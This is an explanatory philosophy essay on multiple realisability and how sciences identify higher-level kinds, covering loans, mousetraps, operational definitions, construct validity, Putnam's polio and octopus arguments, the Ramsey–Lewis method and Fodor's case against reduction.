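# Multiple realisability and how sciences identify higher-level kinds such as debt, organ, perception and life

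## Kinds, markers and what things are made of

Multiple realisability is the possibility that one kind of thing can exist in physically different forms. Philosophers of mind took up the idea in the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam pointed out that octopuses presumably feel pain with nervous systems very different from ours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* notes that the idea also applies to chemical, biological and social types. Loans are an easier example to start with than minds.

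Suppose an importer borrows £50,000 from a bank to pay for a shipment of machine parts and signs a promissory note, a written promise to repay in ninety days. After a month, the bank and the importer convert the note into a database entry, so the loan's only record is now a pattern of charge on a server. The importer still owes the same bank the same sum, due on the same date. The UK's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* allows this conversion for documents used in trade and its financing, if they date from 20 September 2023 or later. The old form ceases to have effect, while "all rights and liabilities relating to the document continue" in the new one.

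The ink and paper have gone, but the same relations remain: who owes whom, how much, by when, and what the bank may do if the money does not arrive. The material still matters, because under the Act an electronic document needs a reliable system that distinguishes it from its copies and prevents more than one person from controlling it at a time. A spreadsheet that anybody could duplicate would not qualify. Before the reform, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023*, English law allowed legal rights to pass with possession of a physical document but had no equivalent provision for a digital one.

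### The vocabulary

A *kind* is a class of things about which a science can make generalisations that hold for new cases. A chemist who has measured the melting point of a few samples of zinc knows what to expect of the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts zinc with a grouping of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar, where nothing learned about one member carries over to the others. Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave a less absurd example of a useless class, the things that someone has transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. The class has many members, but no science has a law about them. Fodor tied kinds to laws for this reason, but admitted that this connects one murky notion to another, since people who disagree about what the kinds are will probably also disagree about what the laws are.

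Many philosophers speak of *natural* kinds, meaning groupings that reflect the structure of the world and do not depend on human interests. Debt is hard to count as a natural kind, because a society's norms and practices may be part of what makes something a debt, and people can change those practices, sometimes in response to the classification itself. Calling debt simply a "kind" leaves open whether it is a natural one and requires only that generalisations about debts carry over to new cases.

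A *construct* is a concept that scientists introduce to organise their observations, such as debt or metabolism. A kind is part of the world rather than a concept, so a construct can fail to match one. Chemists before Lavoisier had the construct of phlogisticated air, but no such kind exists. Jade is a different sort of mismatch, because two distinct minerals share the name.

A *marker* is an observable feature that people use to decide whether something belongs to a kind. Most of us recognise a mousetrap by the sprung metal bar on a small wooden board. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* points out that mousetraps also come as boxes, sheets of adhesive and doses of poison. Somebody who looked only for the bar would miss these.

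The *substrate* of a thing is its material. A *realiser* is the particular physical state or structure that makes something a member of a higher-level kind in a given case. A higher-level kind is one that belongs to a science, such as economics or psychology, whose vocabulary is not that of physics. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro use corkscrews to distinguish substrate from realiser in their critique of multiple realisation, as Janet Levin (2016) explains in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*. A waiter's corkscrew has a single hinged lever, and another common design has two. Either can be made of steel or aluminium. On Polger and Shapiro's view, the two lever designs are different realisers because the levers are part of what enables each device to pull a cork. Swapping steel for aluminium changes the substrate but not how the device pulls corks, so it adds no new realiser. Philosophers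 dispute how strict this test should be, but the example shows that a new material does not always mean a new realiser.

The last pair of terms is *type* and *token*. A type is a general sort, and a token is one instance of it. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines leaving a child the note "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens. One token can also fall under several types. Two spring traps and one glue trap are three tokens of the type mousetrap, but sorting them by mechanism gives two types.

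### Actual cases and possible ones

*Multiple realisation* is the fact that one kind has realisers of different physical kinds. The kitchen with the spring and glue traps already contains an example. *Multiple realisability* is only the possibility of this. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, slightly simplified, a type M is multiply realisable if and only if

- tokens of some type P could realise tokens of M,
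- tokens of some type Q could realise tokens of M, and
- P and Q are different types.

If both cases actually occur, M is multiply realised as well as multiply realisable, but the definition doesn't require them to occur. Even if nobody has ever built a mousetrap out of glass, that alone is no evidence that nobody could.

In some disputes, it is enough that multiple realisation is possible. The best known is over the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, so that pain, say, is the firing of certain nerve fibres. If two types are identical, anything that belongs to one must belong to the other, just as anything with a mass of one kilogram must have a mass of 2.2 pounds. A single possible creature that felt pain without those fibres would therefore refute the identity, even if no such creature existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's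 *Multiple Realizability* explains that this is why metaphysicians have concentrated on realisability.

Philosophers who take their lead from the brain sciences have cared more about actual cases than about imaginary ones such as Martians, which don't help answer their questions. Those questions include whether a neuroscientist can learn about human vision by experimenting on macaques, and whether memory in sea slugs, mice and people is one psychological kind or several.

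In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro argue against falling back on realisability when the evidence for realisation is thin. If nobody can find good evidence that a mental state in fact has several realisers, they argue, it should take more evidence, not less, to show that it could have them. Of thought experiments, they write that "stories about Commander Data are not data", referring to the android in *Star Trek*. Their caution has some support, since people could once conceive of a solid uranium sphere weighing more than a tonne, which turned out to be physically impossible. The refutation of the identity theory can survive that sort of discovery because it requires only possibility in the widest sense, where even the laws of nature may differ. Establishing what an engineer could build requires much more than that.

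The same difference matters for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, distinguishes two ways a substrate might limit which systems can be conscious. On the first view, consciousness consists in a functional role that, as a matter of physical or biological fact, only one sort of mechanism can play. Other realisers are then possible in principle but unavailable in practice. On the second, the mechanism is itself part of what consciousness is, so a different sort of mechanism would fail even if it played the role perfectly. A machine of the wrong sort would lack consciousness on either view, but an argument about what is possible in principle is relevant only to the second.

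### Recognition, membership and reduction

People often confuse three questions about kinds: how we recognise a member of a kind, what makes it a member, and whether the kind reduces to physics.

The features by which people recognise a diamond are not what make it a diamond. A buyer may go by hardness, clarity and sparkle, and cubic zirconia comes close on all three. But a diamond is carbon with a particular crystal lattice, so a zirconia crystal would not be a diamond even if it matched one in every visible respect. Whether something is a mousetrap depends on its capacity to catch or kill mice, not on what it is made of. Yet people recognise diamonds and mousetraps in much the same way, by looking for familiar features. The existence of a reliable marker therefore does not show whether the kind depends on a material or a function, or whether the marker makes something a member or merely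 suggests that it is one, as paralysis may suggest polio.

Sometimes we can easily recognise what something is doing and still doubt whether it belongs to a given kind. Baysan's *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book* begins by asking whether fish swim. Everybody can see what fish do in water, and watching more of them will not settle the question, because the answer depends on what counts as swimming. Fish arguably do not swim if swimming is exactly the kind of thing that humans do, but they do if it is propelling one's body through water to get from one place to another.

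*Functionalism* is one answer to the membership question for mental states. Functionalists hold that a mental state is the state it is because of its *causal role*, the pattern of causes and effects by which we identify it. Tissue damage causes pain, which in turn leads to the belief that one is hurt, the wish for the pain to stop, and wincing or nursing the injured part. On this view, any internal state with that causal role is pain, whatever kind of body it occurs in.

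Ruth Millikan gives a simple example of reduction in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Cooks have a law that baking soda bubbles when you mix it with something sour. To reduce this law to chemistry, we identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. The cooks' law then follows from the laws of chemistry and some facts about valence. Statements like these, which link a term in a higher-level science to a term in a lower-level one, are called *bridge laws*. Fodor doubted that there would ever be bridge laws for economics, because money changes hands as wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically.

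Despite that doubt, Fodor did not think that trade involves anything beyond the physical. On his account, each token exchange is a physical event, even if the type *monetary exchange* matches no type in physics. Functionalism defines pain as whatever plays a certain role, which leaves open whether only physical things can play it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes functionalism as officially neutral between materialism and dualism, though most functionalists have been materialists.

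### The argument from analogy

*Consciousness* here means subjective experience. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* adopts Thomas Nagel's formula, in which a creature is conscious exactly when there is something it is like to be that creature. A patient loses consciousness under deep general anaesthesia and regains it on waking. Nobody can observe another creature's experience directly, so researchers need markers. Ordinary markers, such as verbal reports, are of little use with a newborn or an octopus.

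One proposal is to do for consciousness what other sciences have done for their own kinds. Its simplest form is an argument with two premises:

1. Respectable sciences identify kinds by markers, whatever the substrate.
2. Consciousness is relevantly like those kinds.

Therefore, consciousness may be identified in the same way.

Something like premise one is already widely accepted. Godman, in another review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, writes that many scientists and philosophers rather casually rely on multiple realisation to make sense of things like depression, preferences and institutions, which seem not to reduce to anything more basic. Premise two depends on the word "relevantly". Consciousness differs from a debt in many ways, and the premise is that none of these differences matters to the method. One difference that might matter is that consciousness may depend on the physical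 make-up of brains. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, notes that physical systems can have causal and structural properties that are not multiply realisable, and some critics believe that consciousness depends on such properties.

The closest published argument to this one, in Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea's *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, is more cautious and uses hepatitis as its model. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an abdominal examination. Investigators then noticed two patterns of cases, one that spread in outbreaks and another with a longer incubation period and no obvious chain of transmission. They looked for causes and found several viruses. Tests for those viruses now supplement the old signs and overrule them where necessary. Bayne and Shea propose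 studying consciousness the same way, by collecting its putative marks, checking whether they appear and disappear together, and then asking why. They leave open whether the substrate matters. The common cause might be a form of computation that any suitable material could carry out, or it might lie in the electrochemistry of neurons or in the way brains develop. They also accept that "consciousness" may not refer to a single kind.

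The difference between Bayne and Shea's proposal and the bare argument depends on what "identified" means. If it means "recognised", the conclusion is that we can use markers to recognise which creatures are conscious, which could be true even if consciousness occurred only in living brains. If it refers to what belongs to the kind, the conclusion is that anything with the right functions or relations is conscious, and its material doesn't matter, just as the paper didn't matter to the loan. This stronger conclusion also requires a stronger first premise, that the markers in those other sciences determine what belongs to a kind. For the weaker conclusion, the markers only have to be good evidence of what belongs.

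## How a marker can define a kind or only point to it

A *defining marker* is part of what it is to belong to a kind, as having three straight sides is part of being a triangle. An *evidential marker* makes membership more probable, but later discoveries can still count against membership, as a blood test can show that a diagnosis based on jaundice was wrong. The stronger conclusion about consciousness, that its material doesn't matter, requires defining markers. In the early twentieth century, some physicists and philosophers hoped to define every scientific concept by what people can observe or measure, but most of their successors gave up that hope.

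### Definition by measurement

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), all the known gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had to keep devising new ways to measure them. Understandably, he came to wonder what a concept could mean in conditions where nobody knew how to measure it.

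Bridgman (1927) argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that by any concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations". To find the length of a building plot, for example, we count how many times a measuring rod fits along it. For Bridgman, this procedure is what "length" means. A definition of this sort is called an *operational definition*. Nobody can lay rods to the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light there and back. On Bridgman's view they are, strictly speaking, using a different concept, which should have a different name.

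An operational definition makes a marker define the kind. If length is defined as the result of measuring with a rod, that procedure cannot give the wrong length. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that this makes it pointless to ask whether a method of measurement is valid, though scientists ask this all the time. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, one for each way of measuring them.

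Bridgman allowed two methods to share a name if they gave the same figures wherever both could be used, but he regarded this as a practical convenience. *Operationism again*, a reply to a later defence of Bridgman, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. The example is a little unfair, because Bridgman wanted agreement across the whole range where two methods overlap, and these two would probably give different figures for the next patient. But a lasting agreement would need an explanation, and the obvious one is that both methods measure the same thing. That explanation makes no sense if each method defines its own concept.

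Psychologists took up operational definitions eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured their hunger by the time since their last feeding. If two rats ate six hours ago and one has spent those hours running in a wheel, they are equally hungry by Tolman's measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues can't equate it with time since feeding, because that ignores the energy an animal has used. Tolman did not deny that hunger was a feeling, but he wanted something he could control in an experiment, and a rough evidential marker is enough for that. In 1938 Bridgman admitted that his original statement was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

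### Definitions that leave cases open

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), found trouble even with a word as plain as "soluble". In 1928 he had still held that observation terms could explicitly define every scientific concept, as Lutz, in *Two Constants in Carnap's View on Scientific Theories*, recounts. The obvious definition of "soluble in water" is that whenever the thing is in water, it dissolves. Write S(x) for "x is soluble", W(x, t) for "someone puts x in water at time t" and D(x, t) for "x dissolves at time t". The definition is then:

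S(x) if and only if, for every time t, W(x, t) → D(x, t)

Carnap considers a match that was never in water and that he burnt up completely yesterday. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Here the "if" part, that the match is in water, is false at every time, so the match is soluble under the definition, even though it was made of wood, which does not dissolve.

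Carnap's solution was to move the test condition to the front:

For every x and t, W(x, t) → (S(x) if and only if D(x, t))

In words, if x is put in water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves. Carnap called this a *reduction sentence*. It determines whether something is soluble only if that thing is put in water, so it leaves open whether the match is soluble.

Carnap suggests settling some of the open cases by adding the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Since other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, the match, which was never put in water, was insoluble too. This classifies the match by what it was made of, although solubility is a matter of what a thing does in water. If nobody has ever put a sample of a substance in water, its solubility remains open.

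We could settle all the open cases by stipulation. We could count only things that have actually dissolved as soluble, but then a sugar lump still in its packet is not soluble. Or we could count everything as soluble until it fails the test, but then the burnt match again counts as soluble. Carnap thought that scientists want neither result and prefer to leave such cases to further research.

Many concepts have more than one test. We can measure an electric current by the heat it produces in a wire, by how far it deflects a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it separates from a solution. If each test has its own reduction sentence, the sentences jointly imply the empirical claim that a certain deflection goes with a certain quantity of silver. An experiment could show this claim to be false, and physicists would then have to revise or drop at least one of the tests. Still, Carnap mostly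 thought of new tests as additions to a concept that decide new cases without changing the old verdicts.

### Meaning from a web of laws

In the 1950s, psychologists had many tests for traits such as anxiety, but often no agreed standard to check them against. Cronbach and Meehl used the term *construct validity* for whether such a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, but hardly at all with his social class or career aims. A test of ambition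 should have shown some correlation with career aims, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

None of these results defines anxiety. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from the whole system of laws in which it occurs, which they call a *nomological network*. These laws may connect observable things with one another, constructs with observable things, or constructs with one another. A construct may be only distantly connected to observation, but at least some laws in its network must involve observable things. Cronbach and Meehl accept that, as a result, nobody will know precisely what anxiety is until psychologists have found all the laws about it.

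As a network grows, scientists may give less weight to the marker they started with. People first had the idea of temperature because some things feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury expands roughly in line with how hot things feel. Observers agree more about the mercury than about their sensations, and the melting point of a given material hardly varies when measured with a thermometer. The kinetic theory, which attributes heat to the motion of molecules, later explained why the mercury expands. If a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it but a thermometer gives the same reading for both, we now trust the thermometer and treat touch as a fallible sign of temperature.

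The network also explains, as Bridgman's view could not, why physicists have good reason to think they are measuring the same quantity when they find the temperature of the sun and of the air in a room. They use completely different methods, but one theory covers both.

A short list of behaviours cannot replace the network. Psychologists developed one scale of a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. They later found that professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write a brief description of behaviour that fits both groups. Clinicians who knew the scale could predict both results, but only by using a rough theory of the personality behind the scores.

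The method's weakness is that it takes a lot of work and a reasonably good theory. In psychology the laws are often vague, so the constructs are vague too. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Clusters and the mechanisms behind them

A network of laws may describe which properties occur together without explaining why. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) made the explanation part of the kind. In a *homeostatic property cluster*, many properties tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. "Homeostatic" refers to this stabilising effect.

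Boyd's main example is biological species. Horses share many features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, but a horse that has lost a leg is still a horse. Interbreeding helps to hold this cluster of features together by spreading genes through the population. For Boyd, both the features and this mechanism help define a species, and biologists have to discover how much each counts. Some populations have no definite classification, such as those in between when one species is splitting into two. A sharp boundary would obscure the gradual variation on which evolution depends.

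A property in such a cluster does not quite fit either description of a marker. No single property is necessary, but having enough of them is part of belonging to the kind, so they are more than evidence for something else. If people want to use the kind in explanations and predictions, they can't settle by agreement which properties belong to the cluster. Boyd contrasts genes, whose nature biologists had to discover, with fish forks, which convention can largely define.

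*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (De Canson 2026) applies Boyd's theory to medicine. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells attack myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, and leave plaques that disrupt signals. Plaques on the optic nerve cause vision loss. The damage also appears as lesions on brain scans, and many patients respond well to drugs that suppress the immune system. This immune attack explains why these quite different markers occur together.

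A disease's mechanism does not always settle how many diseases there are. In the relapsing-remitting form of multiple sclerosis, some of the myelin regrows and symptoms ease for a time. In the primary-progressive form, de Canson writes, neither happens. The two forms count as one disease if we describe the mechanism broadly, and as two if we describe it in more detail. Doctors do both, depending on what they need to know. This freedom has limits, since no description of a mechanism would cover multiple sclerosis and heart disease but nothing else.

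Boyd's theory fits some kinds better than others. De Canson mentions chemical elements, which seem to be kinds because of the number of protons in their atoms rather than any mechanism. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, argue more generally that the theory neglects many kinds, although it is becoming the received view in the philosophy of science.

### Polio and water

The polio example comes from Hilary Putnam's attack on logical behaviourism, the view that statements about the mind are statements about actual and possible behaviour. Logical behaviourists took their model from mathematics, where Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets. Talk about numbers thus became talk about sets, and numbers were said to be *logical constructions* out of sets. If pains are logical constructions out of behaviour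 in the same way, then actual and possible behaviour such as wincing, groaning and saying "ouch" is all there is to pain, rather than just a sign of it.

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, compared pain with diseases. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After researchers discovered that a virus caused it, doctors said that some patients who had shown every symptom but did not have the virus had never had polio. They overruled the old test in cases where it had given a clear answer, rather than only extending it to new cases, as Carnap had pictured. The symptoms had therefore been evidential markers, even when doctors had no better test.

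Putnam made the same point about multiple sclerosis, whose cause was unknown. If researchers found a virus that almost always caused it, they could then find patients with all the symptoms but a different condition, and patients with the disease but none of the usual symptoms. A good dictionary would therefore define multiple sclerosis as the disease "normally responsible for some or all of the following symptoms", not as the symptoms themselves. Putnam concluded that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". Polio causes paralysis, so it can't simply be paralysis and the other symptoms. For the same reason, pain can't simply be a disposition to wince, because it causes the wincing.

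Putnam rejects the view that "polio" meant the symptoms before the virus was discovered and the disease caused by the virus afterwards. If the word had meant the symptoms, doctors who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" before the discovery would have been wrong, because some cases with those symptoms had other causes. A doctor who saw all the textbook symptoms and said "this may not be polio" would have contradicted himself. It is more natural to say that this doctor had a reasonable suspicion, which a test could later confirm. Putnam cites no case records, but his argument depends only on these remarks having made sense.

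Putnam imagined "super-spartans" to show that people can be in pain without behaving as if they are. They have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, although they will calmly report that they are in agony. Their even stricter descendants refuse to mention pain and pretend not to know the word. If this story is coherent, no behaviour is necessary for pain. A behaviourist might object that nobody could tell whether such people were in pain, but Putnam replied that investigators could find other evidence by examining their brains. He accepted that pain differs from a disease in some ways. Someone can have polio without knowing it, but he thought nobody could have a severe pain without knowing it, or hallucinate one.

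The standard parallel is water, which people recognised for thousands of years as the clear, tasteless liquid that falls as rain and fills lakes before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. In 1975, Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes the same but has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviated to XYZ. Most philosophers agree with him that XYZ would not be water. We pick water out by its familiar features, but whether something else belongs to the kind depends on its chemical composition.

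### The Ramsey–Lewis method

Putnam's dictionary definition of a disease picks it out as whatever is responsible for certain effects. Around 1970, David Lewis developed a general method for writing definitions of this sort, building on an idea that Frank Ramsey had in 1929. The method starts from a theory that contains the term we want to define. Here is a toy theory of pain:

1. Tissue damage causes pain.
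2. Pain causes distress.
3. Pain and distress together cause wincing.

First, we join the clauses into one sentence and replace "pain" with a variable: tissue damage causes x, x causes distress, and x and distress together cause wincing. This is not yet a claim, because x does not stand for anything in particular. We then put "there is a state x such that" in front. The result, the theory's *Ramsey sentence*, is a claim that some state has these causes and effects, and it does not contain the word "pain". Finally, we define pain by the place that x occupies in the sentence.

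The word "distress" is still there, and it is also a mental term. If we defined distress as something that pain causes, and pain as something that causes distress, we would be going round in a circle. Lewis avoided this by replacing all the terms in need of definition at once:

There are states x and y such that tissue damage causes x, x causes y, and x and y together cause wincing.

Pain is now whatever fills the place of x, and distress whatever fills the place of y. The only other terms are "tissue damage", "wincing" and "causes", which we understand without knowing anything about pain.

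The super-spartans are a counterexample to the third clause, since they have pain and distress but do not wince. We could improve the theory by stating that people in pain wince unless they want to hide it, and by replacing "want" with a variable too. Putnam had insisted that pain leads to behaviour only in combination with beliefs, desires and attitudes. The Ramsey–Lewis method can allow for this because it defines a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. A logical behaviourist cannot, because they have to define each state by behaviour alone.

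### Role or role-filler

Suppose, as philosophers often do for simplicity, that the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, occupies the place of x in human beings. The definition still lets us identify pain with either of two things.

- Pain is the *role*. To be in pain is to be in some state or other that has these causes and effects.
- Pain is the *role-filler*. Pain is the particular state that has them, which in human beings is the firing of C-fibres.

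The phrase "the prime minister" is similarly ambiguous. In "the prime minister appoints the cabinet", it usually refers to whoever holds the office, but in "the prime minister has a cold", it refers to a particular person.

Whether pain is the role or the filler matters when different creatures have different fillers. Suppose an octopus has no C-fibres but has a state with the right causes and effects. If pain is the role, the octopus and a person in pain are alike in having a state that plays that role. If pain is the filler, they are in different states, and it seems that only one of them can be in pain.

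Lewis favoured the filler and had an answer to this difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with his lottery example. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Both would be in pain, but the word "pain" would pick out a different state in each.

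The Ramsey sentence doesn't determine whether a kind is defined by a role or by what fills it. Doctors defined polio by the filler. They looked for whatever caused the symptoms, and once they found it, they used it to determine who had the disease. We define mousetraps by the role, since anything that does the job counts.

### Changing what lies beneath

We can often find out whether people treat markers as defining a kind or only pointing to it by keeping the markers the same, changing what underlies them, and asking whether people still classify the thing the same way. They have to know about the change, because otherwise their answers would only show how good the imitation was.

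| Kind | What stays the same | What changes beneath | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousetrap | It catches mice | Glue replaces the spring | Still a mousetrap |
| Loan | Who owes whom, how much and by when | A database entry replaces the paper | Still the same loan |
| Polio | All the symptoms | The virus is absent | Not polio |
| Water | Appearance, taste and everyday uses | XYZ replaces H₂O | Not water |

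If the verdict stays the same, that change made no difference to membership, though other changes might, such as moving the importer's loan to a spreadsheet that anyone could copy. If the verdict changes, something beneath the markers matters, but the test may not show what. A patient without the polio virus also lacks the tissue damage it causes, and the doctors could care about either.

The result also depends on which markers we hold fixed. An actor can reproduce all the outward signs of pain without being in pain. This counts against defining pain by outward behaviour, but not against defining it by causal role, because the actor has no tissue damage and no inner state that causes distress. To test whether pain is a role, we would also have to keep the causes and effects of the inner states, and change only which physical states have those causes and effects. We would be much less confident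 of the verdict in that case, because there is no agreed test for pain like the one for the polio virus.

The polio case also shows that a kind identified by markers need not be multiply realisable. Doctors successfully used polio's many markers before they knew its cause, but it has only one cause. Putnam's dictionary definition allows for one cause or several, and only research could determine which. Even finding several causes would not settle whether the kind is multiply realisable, because scientists might then divide it, as doctors did when they found that different viruses cause hepatitis.

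The comparison of pain with polio is therefore compatible with the view that pain is a single type of brain state, which we know through its effects. Putnam rejected that view, but he needed a separate argument to do so.

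## Fodor's argument that higher-level kinds need no common substrate

Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that pain is not a brain state. In 1974, Fodor extended the argument from minds to economics and the other higher-level sciences. Both attacked a programme that Putnam had defended in 1958.

### The unity of science

That year, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, Oppenheim and Putnam proposed that scientists might eventually explain everything with the laws of one basic science. They arranged the world in six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Things on each level above the first consist of parts from the level below, and in a *micro-reduction*, scientists use a theory of the parts to explain how the wholes behave.

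They agreed that it would be far-fetched to explain human behaviour directly from atomic physics. But neurons might explain psychology, biochemistry might explain neurons, and atomic physics might explain biochemistry. Psychology would then reduce to physics in principle, even if nobody could do the calculation for a single person.

Oppenheim and Putnam supported this hypothesis with past successes. Crick and Watson's model of DNA had recently explained in molecular terms how cells copy genetic information. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had designed networks of simplified neurons that could solve any problem for which there is a fixed procedure, which suggested how a brain might think. Oppenheim and Putnam also cited Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, because economists explain it by the choices of individual people. Fodor later used Gresham's law and computing machines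 to argue the opposite, and subtitled his paper "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis".

Fodor was arguing more specifically against the sort of reduction that Ernest Nagel had described in *The Structure of Science* (1961). For Nagel, one science reduces to another when the other's theory explains its laws. This is easy to understand when the two share a vocabulary, as when Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies. It is harder to see how mechanics could explain the laws of heat, because mechanics has no term for temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* quotes Nagel's two conditions for such cases. *Connectability* requires assumptions, called bridge laws, that link each missing term to something in the more basic science. *Derivability* requires that the laws of the reduced science follow logically from the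 more basic theory and the bridge laws.

Nagel's main example was the law relating the pressure p, volume V and absolute temperature T of a fixed quantity of an ideal gas, where k is a constant:

pV = kT

If we treat the gas as a crowd of tiny elastic balls, Newton's mechanics and a statistical assumption about their motion give a different equation, where E is the total kinetic energy of the balls:

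pV = ⅔E

We can't derive the gas law from this alone, because temperature does not appear in it. The gas law follows once we add the bridge law kT = ⅔E, which relates temperature to E.

Oppenheim and Putnam had used a looser notion of reduction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from Nagel's. For them, one theory reduces another if it explains all the same observations and is at least as well systematised. A theory could meet these conditions without a bridge law for every term, so an argument against bridge laws does not directly refute their view. Fodor acknowledged in a note that the reductionism he attacked was stronger than what many philosophers of science believed, but he suspected that many of the weaker versions had the same basic defect.

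### The octopus

Putnam asked what would have to be true if pain were a physical and chemical state of the brain. His argument is roughly this:

1. If pain is a type of brain state, then there is one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether it is a mammal, a reptile or an octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.
2. It is unlikely that there is such a state.

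Therefore, it is unlikely that pain is a type of brain state.

The second premise is a guess about evolution, and Putnam mentioned some evidence against it. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different types of cell, and ended up with almost the same structure. The same might have happened with pain. But brain-state theorists believe that every psychological state is a brain state, so a single counterexample would refute their theory, such as hunger being one physical state in people and another in octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a counterexample exists.

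Todorović and Bregant (2025) complain in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds* that Putnam never gave an actual case of two creatures in the same mental state but different physical states. They are right, although Putnam claimed only that his hypothesis was more plausible than its rival.

Putnam's hypothesis was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He imagined describing an organism with a table that gives the probabilities of its next state and its movements for each current state and combination of sensory inputs. The table doesn't specify what the states physically consist of, so pain is a role rather than the physical state that fills it. He also argued that if two animals behave alike, this is some reason to think they have a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to think they are physically similar in detail. As in his comparison with polio, we recognise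 pain by behaviour, which is only evidence of the functional state that explains it.

A brain-state theorist could try to avoid the objection by defining pain as "the human state or the octopus state" and calling the combination a single physical state. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc and wrote that it "does not have to be taken seriously", but Fodor gave a detailed reason for rejecting such definitions.

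### What a reduction has to match

Fodor starts with a law of a *special science*, meaning any science other than basic physics:

(1) S₁x → S₂x

This means that situations of the first kind bring about situations of the second. For example, heating the gas in a sealed, rigid container raises its pressure. (Chemists and physicists would both claim this law, but it is simple enough to show the pattern.) To reduce it, we need two bridge laws and a law of physics:

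(2a) S₁x ↔ P₁x
(2b) S₂x ↔ P₂x
(3) P₁x → P₂x

In the example, (2a) matches the rise in temperature with a rise in the average kinetic energy of the molecules. (2b) matches the rise in pressure with a rise in the force of their impacts on each square centimetre of the walls. (3) is the mechanical law that faster molecules in the same space hit the walls harder and more often. We can get from S₁ to P₁, from P₁ to P₂, and from P₂ to S₂, which gives the original law. A whole science reduces to physics if we can derive all its laws this way, through as many intermediate sciences as we need.

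Fodor ties kinds to laws, so if every law of economics reduces to physics in this way, every economic kind must have a matching physical kind that applies to exactly the same cases. The match must also be a law, so it can't be a coincidence.

### Physical events without physical kinds

Fodor thought that many philosophers accepted this demand because they confused it with a weaker one. They wanted to say that the laws of physics apply to every event, including those in an economy or a mind. *Token physicalism* was his name for the claim that every event studied in the sciences is a physical event. *Type physicalism* is roughly the claim that every property mentioned in a scientific law is a physical property.

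Birthday presents show why the second claim is stronger. Each present, such as a bicycle or a scarf, is a physical object that a physicist could in principle describe completely. It doesn't follow that physics has a kind *birthday present*, or that presents have anything physical in common that other bicycles and scarves lack. But if being a birthday present were a physical property, every instance of it would be physical too.

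Fodor takes reduction to require token physicalism and also a physical kind for every higher-level kind. He therefore reads bridge laws as identities between events. If they stated only correlations, a dualist could accept them all and say that each pain regularly accompanies a brain event but is not itself physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes a continuing dispute over whether Nagel's own bridge laws state identities or something weaker.

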